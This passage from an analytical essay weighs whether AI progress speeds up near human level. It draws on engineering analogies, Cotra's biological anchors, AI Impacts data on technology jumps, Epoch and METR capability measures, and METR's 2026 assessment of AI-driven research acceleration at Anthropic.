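Fusion is the clearest example of how a forecast can go wrong by relying on the wrong key quantity. In 1978 a machine at Princeton heated its fuel to about 60 million degrees, four times as hot as the centre of the Sun. Shorty might have chosen temperature as the key quantity and predicted power plants in the early 1980s. But the Sun holds its fuel together by gravity, which engineers cannot copy, and it can burn very slowly because it is enormous. Each cubic metre of its core gives off under 300 watts, about as much as a compost heap. In 1997 a European reactor produced several hundred times more power per cubic metre than that, but still used more power than it produced. In 2022 the National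 Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules from fusion using 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers drew around 300 megajoules from the grid.

The brain is small and runs on 20 watts, so its success doesn't depend on a resource that engineers could never supply.

Engineers developed solar cells with almost no help from studying leaves. Edmond Becquerel discovered in 1839 that light could produce a current, and the later technology came from the physics of semiconductors. A typical crop stores about 1 per cent of the sunlight that falls on it, whereas a solar cell built in 1954 converted about 6 per cent and good panels now convert over 20 per cent. Solar cells overtook plants early because they do a simpler job, making only electricity while a leaf makes fuel. AI could likewise overtake people in many valuable tasks without meeting the definition of human-level AI.

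Dialysis has saved lives for eighty years but is still far worse than the kidneys it replaces. A patient typically spends about twelve hours a week attached to a machine much larger than two kidneys, and the treatment does only part of their work. Dialysis did not quickly approach the performance of kidneys, even though researchers knew in some detail how kidneys filter blood.

Self-replicating cells are the strongest counterexample to arguments based on the brain's modest resources. A gut bacterium can copy itself in about twenty minutes, using cheap chemicals and almost no energy, and its genome holds little more than a megabyte. John von Neumann described how a machine could copy itself in the late 1940s, and biologists have since read the bacterium's full genome, but engineers still cannot build an equivalent from scratch. A small program and modest resource needs clearly don't guarantee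 that people will find a design quickly. However, AI developers can set every weight in a network, while engineers have no easy way to put molecules where they want them, and far more money now goes into AI.

These five cases cannot provide a success rate, because the result would depend on which cases were chosen. Someone who picked birds and leaves would be optimistic, while someone who picked the Sun and the living cell would not. The result also depends on what is measured, since a solar cell captures energy better than a leaf but cannot grow. Nor can these cases show whether a natural example speeds up engineering, because that would require comparing them with technologies that had no obvious model in nature, such as the telephone.

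### The comparison behind Cotra's estimate

Cotra (2020) based part of her forecast in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* on how engineered designs compare with evolved ones. David Schneider-Joseph, commenting on Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, quoted her estimate as about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one. Her reference points included dialysis machines, which are less efficient than kidneys; solar panels, which are more efficient than leaves; and the energy efficiency of the V100, a computer chip.

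A V100 chip performs up to about 1e14 FLOP/s on 300 watts, or 3.3e11 operations per joule. At Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain does the equivalent of 5e13 operations per joule, about 150 times as many (2.2 orders of magnitude).

*Open Thread 422* relayed Schneider-Joseph's objection that most of these reference points had little to do with AI algorithms in 2020 and would have produced much the same number twenty years earlier or later. This matters because Cotra's model starts from the state of algorithms in 2020 and adds yearly progress. At the roughly 30 per cent a year she assumed, algorithms improve about 190-fold in twenty years, or 2.3 orders of magnitude. A forecaster who used the same comparison in 2000 would have rated the algorithms of 2000 as highly as Cotra rated those of 2020, and would have predicted human-level AI correspondingly sooner.

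The objection is right that kidneys and leaves can't indicate how good AI algorithms were in a given year, though they might indicate how good engineered designs tend to be in general. But this has a limited effect on the forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra combined the comparison with a second one, between animals and AI programs with similar amounts of computation, such as a honeybee and a program that played the video game StarCraft. She ended up penalising AI by one order of magnitude, which raised her figure from 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s. A penalty of 2.5 orders would have added at least 1.5 orders to the training requirement, which would take about 2.7 years to cover at the 3.6-fold yearly growth she expected.

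### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in technology generally, whether or not the technology had an example in nature. It measured each jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equaled. A leap in computer chess ratings in 2007, for example, equaled a little over five years. The group found that single advances of more than about ten years were rare on measures people care about. It had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases, but had not finished its investigation. These cases don't give a probability without a count of the technologies searched, but their rarity puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects a jump from AI.

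The finding excludes measures that start at zero. For example, the number of scooters of a new brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production, which this method would count as infinitely many years of progress, even though the change is uninteresting. This exclusion might seem to remove the cases Erdil has in mind, since his argument is largely about tasks that AI systems cannot yet do at all. AI Impacts replies that an important new ability should also show up on some older, broader measure. If an AI system suddenly gained a skill that could transform the economy, the profit that a given amount of resources can produce should jump.

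A machine might also have to be far better than people at some things before it can replace them. By the time driverless cars are safe enough in every situation, they may be much better than human drivers at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve abruptly when these cars become common. AI Impacts answers that the same should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another, yet large jumps are rare. New technology also usually takes over a job in parts, while people do the rest.

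Progress can have a good chance of accelerating even if a sudden jump is unlikely. The Wrights' first powered flights barely beat Lilienthal's gliding distance, and they increased their own distance 150-fold over the next two years through repeated flights and repairs.

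## Whether AI progress has sped up near human performance

If AI progress speeds up near the human level, the speed-up should show up in tasks where machines have already passed people, and in general measures of AI ability from the last few years. The general measures show a speed-up in 2024. There is also fairly good evidence of another speed-up since late 2025, inside the AI company Anthropic. The causes of these speed-ups are much harder to determine.

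### Crossing the human range

Some people expect machines to pass through the human range quickly because they think the range is narrow. All human brains have similar designs, so the gap between a beginner at chess and the world champion might be tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and the beginner. A machine that had caught up with the beginner would then be close to passing the champion. AI Impacts looked at how long machines took to get from beginner to champion level in several tasks.

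| Task | Part of the human range | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any human | about 49 |
| Go | Beginner to better than any human | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner to top professional or better | about 20 |
| Recognising images (ImageNet) | Untrained person to trained person | 3 |

Chess has the best data, because a rating system puts people and programs on one scale. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives ratings of around 800 for a beginner and 2882 for the highest human rating on record. Programs took 49 years to cover that distance, an average gain of about 42 points a year. At that rate, each year's best program would score roughly 56 per cent against the previous year's. Programs played at beginner level almost as soon as they could play at all, so crossing the human range took up most of the history of computer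 chess. Go programs also took decades to cross the human range. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), they reached beginner level by 1987 at the latest and passed the best players in 2017.

The other two rows are less reliable. The StarCraft study (Korzekwa 2020) lists the end point as superhuman, but a summary by AI Impacts (2020) calls it only "high professional level". The three years for ImageNet cover a much narrower range of skill than beginner to champion. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* points out that for some other tasks, nobody can calculate a crossing time because researchers test the programs only against experts.

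These results are strong evidence against a narrow human range, at least in board games, but weaker evidence about AI in general. A chess program can't help anyone design a better one, and early chess programs chose moves by searching enormous numbers of positions, which is very different from how people play. So neither a brain-like algorithm nor AI help with research was available to speed up progress.

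### Why a test score can jump while ability grows steadily

A recent case looks very different. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5 per cent at the launch in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026. These scores come from different versions of the test. The original had 50 problems, and in June 2026 Epoch AI replaced it with a corrected set of 43, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems.

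Even on an unchanged test, a rise like this wouldn't show that ability had accelerated. Test designers often model the chance that someone answers a question correctly as

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's or model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak. In the table below, a is 1 and ability rises by equal steps.

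| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a correct answer | Gain from the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | |
| −2 | 12% | 7 points |
| −1 | 27% | 15 points |
| 0 | 50% | 23 points |
| 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 3 | 95% | 7 points |

The score climbs three times as fast in the middle as at the ends, even though ability grows at a constant rate. If every Tier 4 problem were equally hard, going from 5 to 97.6 per cent would take 6.6 units of ability, or a little under half a unit a month for fourteen months. The score would then rise by about 3 points in the first month and 12 points in a month near the middle. Real problems differ in difficulty, which makes the rise more gradual, but the score still rises fastest in the middle. People notice a test when models begin to do well on it, which is also when scores rise fastest.

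### General measures of ability since 2024

Epoch AI says that models tend to reach the top of a test within one to three years, after which the test can't measure further progress. Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the same kind of statistical model as above. According to its newsletter, the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, a speed-up of roughly 90 per cent.

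The slower rate is less certain than the faster one. In the table Epoch AI published with its analysis, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, with an uncertainty range from about 115 to 133. The best model thirteen months later, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 127.3. The record then rose by almost 27 points in nineteen months. Much of the difference between the two rates therefore comes from the year in which no model clearly beat GPT-4. If GPT-4's true score was a few points lower, the record rose more during that year than the table shows. Epoch AI also warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

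Since then, the pace among released models has held steady. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, according to a page Epoch AI published that month. That is 17 points above GPT-5's score thirteen months earlier, or about 16 points a year.

Equal steps on the index also may not be equal gains in capability. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't really the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. A straight line on the index could be a curve on another reasonable scale. People also write new tests with current models in mind, so the models partly shape the scale used to measure them.

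METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses units that are easier to interpret. It times how long skilled people take to do tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the original set, which ranged from steps lasting a few seconds to research problems lasting eight hours. METR fits a curve to each model's success rate to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50 per cent time horizon.

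Estimates of the time horizon all show faster growth, but they differ on how much faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, reported that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected recent values downward by up to 20 per cent, and other groups' estimates later in 2026 put the doubling time closer to four months. Epoch AI found a 40 per cent speed-up in this measure, starting in October 2024.

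AI time horizons are now almost too long for METR's tasks to measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the January update raised the number of tasks taking eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR still considers measurements above sixteen hours unreliable. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached sixteen hours by the spring of 2026. Time horizons can therefore confirm the speed-up of 2024, but they can't show whether progress has sped up again since.

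### What changed in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested what shape the speed-up had. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures of AI capability, from a straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity on a particular date. It then checked how well each curve predicted later models' results, mainly over the next six months.

Two separate straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, gave the best predictions on three of the measures (the index, METR's horizon and a combined mathematics score). Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers train them with heavy use of reinforcement learning. They started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Several other curves predicted almost as well, so the data don't show whether the pace changed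 once or is still accelerating. Only continuing acceleration would fit the idea that progress keeps speeding up as AI gets closer to human performance.

The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In this test, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained models for such restricted conditions, but notes that it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

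The three measures on which progress did speed up consist largely of mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in these subjects automatically, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. If developers had found something like the brain's learning algorithm, one would expect faster progress on a much wider range of tasks, including those where feedback is slow or vague. Reasoning models, like people, work through a problem before they answer, but they learn to do so from far more practice than any person gets.

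Spending also contributed, mainly by sustaining the earlier trend. Training compute had already been growing steadily for years, so its growth alone can't explain a change of pace in 2024. But developers had been using very little of their compute for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that part much faster than the total. They can't keep doing so once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the compute, and progress may then slow towards its earlier rate.

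None of these causes requires anyone to have found the brain's algorithm. They fit Erdil's point that developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation. This supports his forecast of surprises, but not the idea that being near the human level causes them.

### Machines that do AI research

Human researchers also show that minds at the human level can improve AI. A machine that matched them at research could do so too, and a company could run many copies of it. This is the strongest reason the human example gives to expect faster progress. The machine would have to do research as well as humans and be cheap enough to run in many copies, but it wouldn't have to work like a brain.

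*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains why the effect could arrive suddenly. The world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the amount of thinking that AI systems can do grows hundreds of times faster. Suppose human researchers supply 100 units of effort and add 4 per cent a year, and AI supplies one unit and grows tenfold a year. Total effort rises by 13 per cent in the first year, 83 per cent in the second and over 400 per cent in the third. Both growth rates stay the same throughout, but AI is at first too small a part of the total to matter, and it becomes the larger part around the time it catches up with people.

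More effort may not bring proportionally more progress, because the easy discoveries come first. Suppose each doubling of AI's efficiency multiplies research output by f, and the next doubling takes d times as much research as the last. The time it takes is then multiplied by

d / f

If f is larger than d, each doubling comes sooner than the one before, and growth sustains itself. If f is smaller, progress slows unless developers keep adding chips or people. With f equal to 2 and the first doubling taking a year, the next ones take:

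| Extra research needed each time (d) | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 9 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 3 times | 18 months | 27 months | 41 months |

In the top row, the total time stays below four years no matter how many doublings are added, so the formula predicts unlimited progress within four years. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) calls this hyperbolic growth and notes that real systems run into limits long before that point, which usually bends the curve into an S shape. The value of f is as uncertain as that of d. If researchers spend much of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments, making AI twice as efficient might multiply research output by only 1.4, in which case even the top row would show a slowdown.

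### The speed-up at Anthropic

AI companies have published high figures for the share of this work their systems already do. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, though its own models made the ratings. Such figures don't measure how much faster the work is going, since a company could hand over a quarter of its tasks and go no faster if something else was holding it up.

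Staff estimates have a similar problem. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The estimates came from informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence. In May 2026, METR had already criticised an earlier survey's sample size and question framing.

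Even if the employees were right, the company wouldn't move 12 times as fast. Suppose a project takes 100 days, half spent on people's work and half spent waiting for experiments to run. Doing the people's work 12 times faster would cut the total to 54 days, a speed-up of 1.85 times. In a discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa of METR about Anthropic's code output, a commenter calculated that if research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, and coding used to take half the time, then cutting coding time to zero would only double output.

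The best evidence is the measured pace of research across a whole AI company. Anthropic has set a threshold, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it said it did not believe its models had reached that point, as the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.) Anthropic then let METR examine its internal data for eleven weeks.

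METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, reports that Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate on the company's own version of the Epoch index (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

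METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Rodriguez reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but in METR's view they can't explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration comes from using AI. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, other causes alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times. People still direct the research and mostly use AI as an assistant, so AI began to help before it could replace a researcher.

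There are several reasons for caution:

- Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80 per cent.
- The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR raised both points itself.
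- The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the data, and it falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). One explanation METR considers is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.
- Much of the speed-up shows only in unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking just at public models could reasonably have seen no general change of pace.

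On the other hand, Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Biological Anchors and now works at METR, thinks Anthropic seems to have crossed its threshold already. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) makes a more cautious claim, that the company's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July, before Anthropic said they had not.

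Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much", in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic's research has likely sped up, and AI is probably a large part of the reason, but accepting the exact figures requires trusting METR's judgement.

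One year of faster progress also doesn't show whether f is larger than d, because AI help could double the pace once without speeding it up further. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

### The limits of learning from human work

There is also a case for expecting progress to slow down near the human level. A network that learns by predicting text scores best when it matches what people would write, including their mistakes. While it is far below human ability, almost all the text it trains on is better than what it can produce. As it catches up, it can learn from less and less of that text, and none of it is better than the best human work.

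Imitation can still make a model somewhat better than the people it imitates. If a thousand mediocre chess players choose moves in the same position, their most popular choice is often better than a typical player's, because many of their mistakes differ. A model can also combine knowledge from more fields than any one person has mastered. But imitation can't correct a mistake that everyone makes, and Byrnes expects language models to stall for roughly this reason.

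When a program can check the answer, reinforcement learning avoids the limit because the model no longer needs an example from a person who could solve the problem. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past a shortage of good data fairly smoothly by training models on data from their own attempts, in simulations or in the real world. The evidence so far fits a mixture of these views. Progress has sped up in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, but there is much less evidence of a speed-up elsewhere. If this continues, AI will go far beyond people in some subjects while staying near the level of its human examples in others, such as judging whether a business plan is sound.

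### No single level to approach

"Near human level" is also hard to define for systems whose abilities are so uneven. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that on METR's older set of tasks, the model had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. The first figure is almost eleven times the second, so if both double every four months, the model was about fourteen months further along by the 50 per cent standard than by the 80 per cent one. That gap comes from changing the success rate on a single set of software tasks, and the differences between whole fields are far larger.

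A high test score may not mean that a model is useful in practice. Second Thoughts notes that by 2018 language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension test but were useless for most real work.

If AI passes people at different tasks in different years, an overall measure will average across the tasks, and progress could look steady even if it sped up sharply around the time AI passed people at each one. Human-level AI, which has to do nearly all cognitive tasks, would arrive when the slowest abilities caught up. This is less of a problem for the argument about AI research than for the others, because that argument requires machines to be good at only one kind of work. But that also means the speed-up may come well before human-level AI, or may have begun already, and has little to do with AI being close to the human level in general.

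### Observations that would favour the human example

The explanations predict speed-ups at different times, so future results could help distinguish them. If reinforcement learning caused the 2024 speed-up, progress should have sped up at about the same time on tasks that are easy to check automatically, whether models were close to human ability or far below it. If the cause is being near human level, progress on each task should speed up as models approach human ability in it, and the dates should be spread over many years. Epoch AI found that one split between two kinds of model fits three different measures, which points towards reinforcement learning.

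The explanations also lead to different predictions. If progress returns to about 8 points a year on the Epoch index once reinforcement learning has taken up its share of the budget, that would suggest the fast period came from a one-off shift in spending. If AI research assistants are now the main cause, progress should keep getting faster even in a year when a company's computation and staff hardly grow, and companies with the best internal models should increase their lead over rivals with similar budgets. Seeing both of these patterns would support the part of the argument that uses human researchers as its example, but not the part about the brain's learning algorithm.

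The strongest evidence for a missing algorithm would be a model that learned an unfamiliar job from about as much practice as a person needs, without using extra computation to make up for the limited practice. If such a model appeared, progress should speed up first in work where experience is slow and expensive to get, such as running a laboratory or managing a factory. Existing methods have brought the fastest gains in almost the opposite kind of work, where experience is quick and cheap to get.
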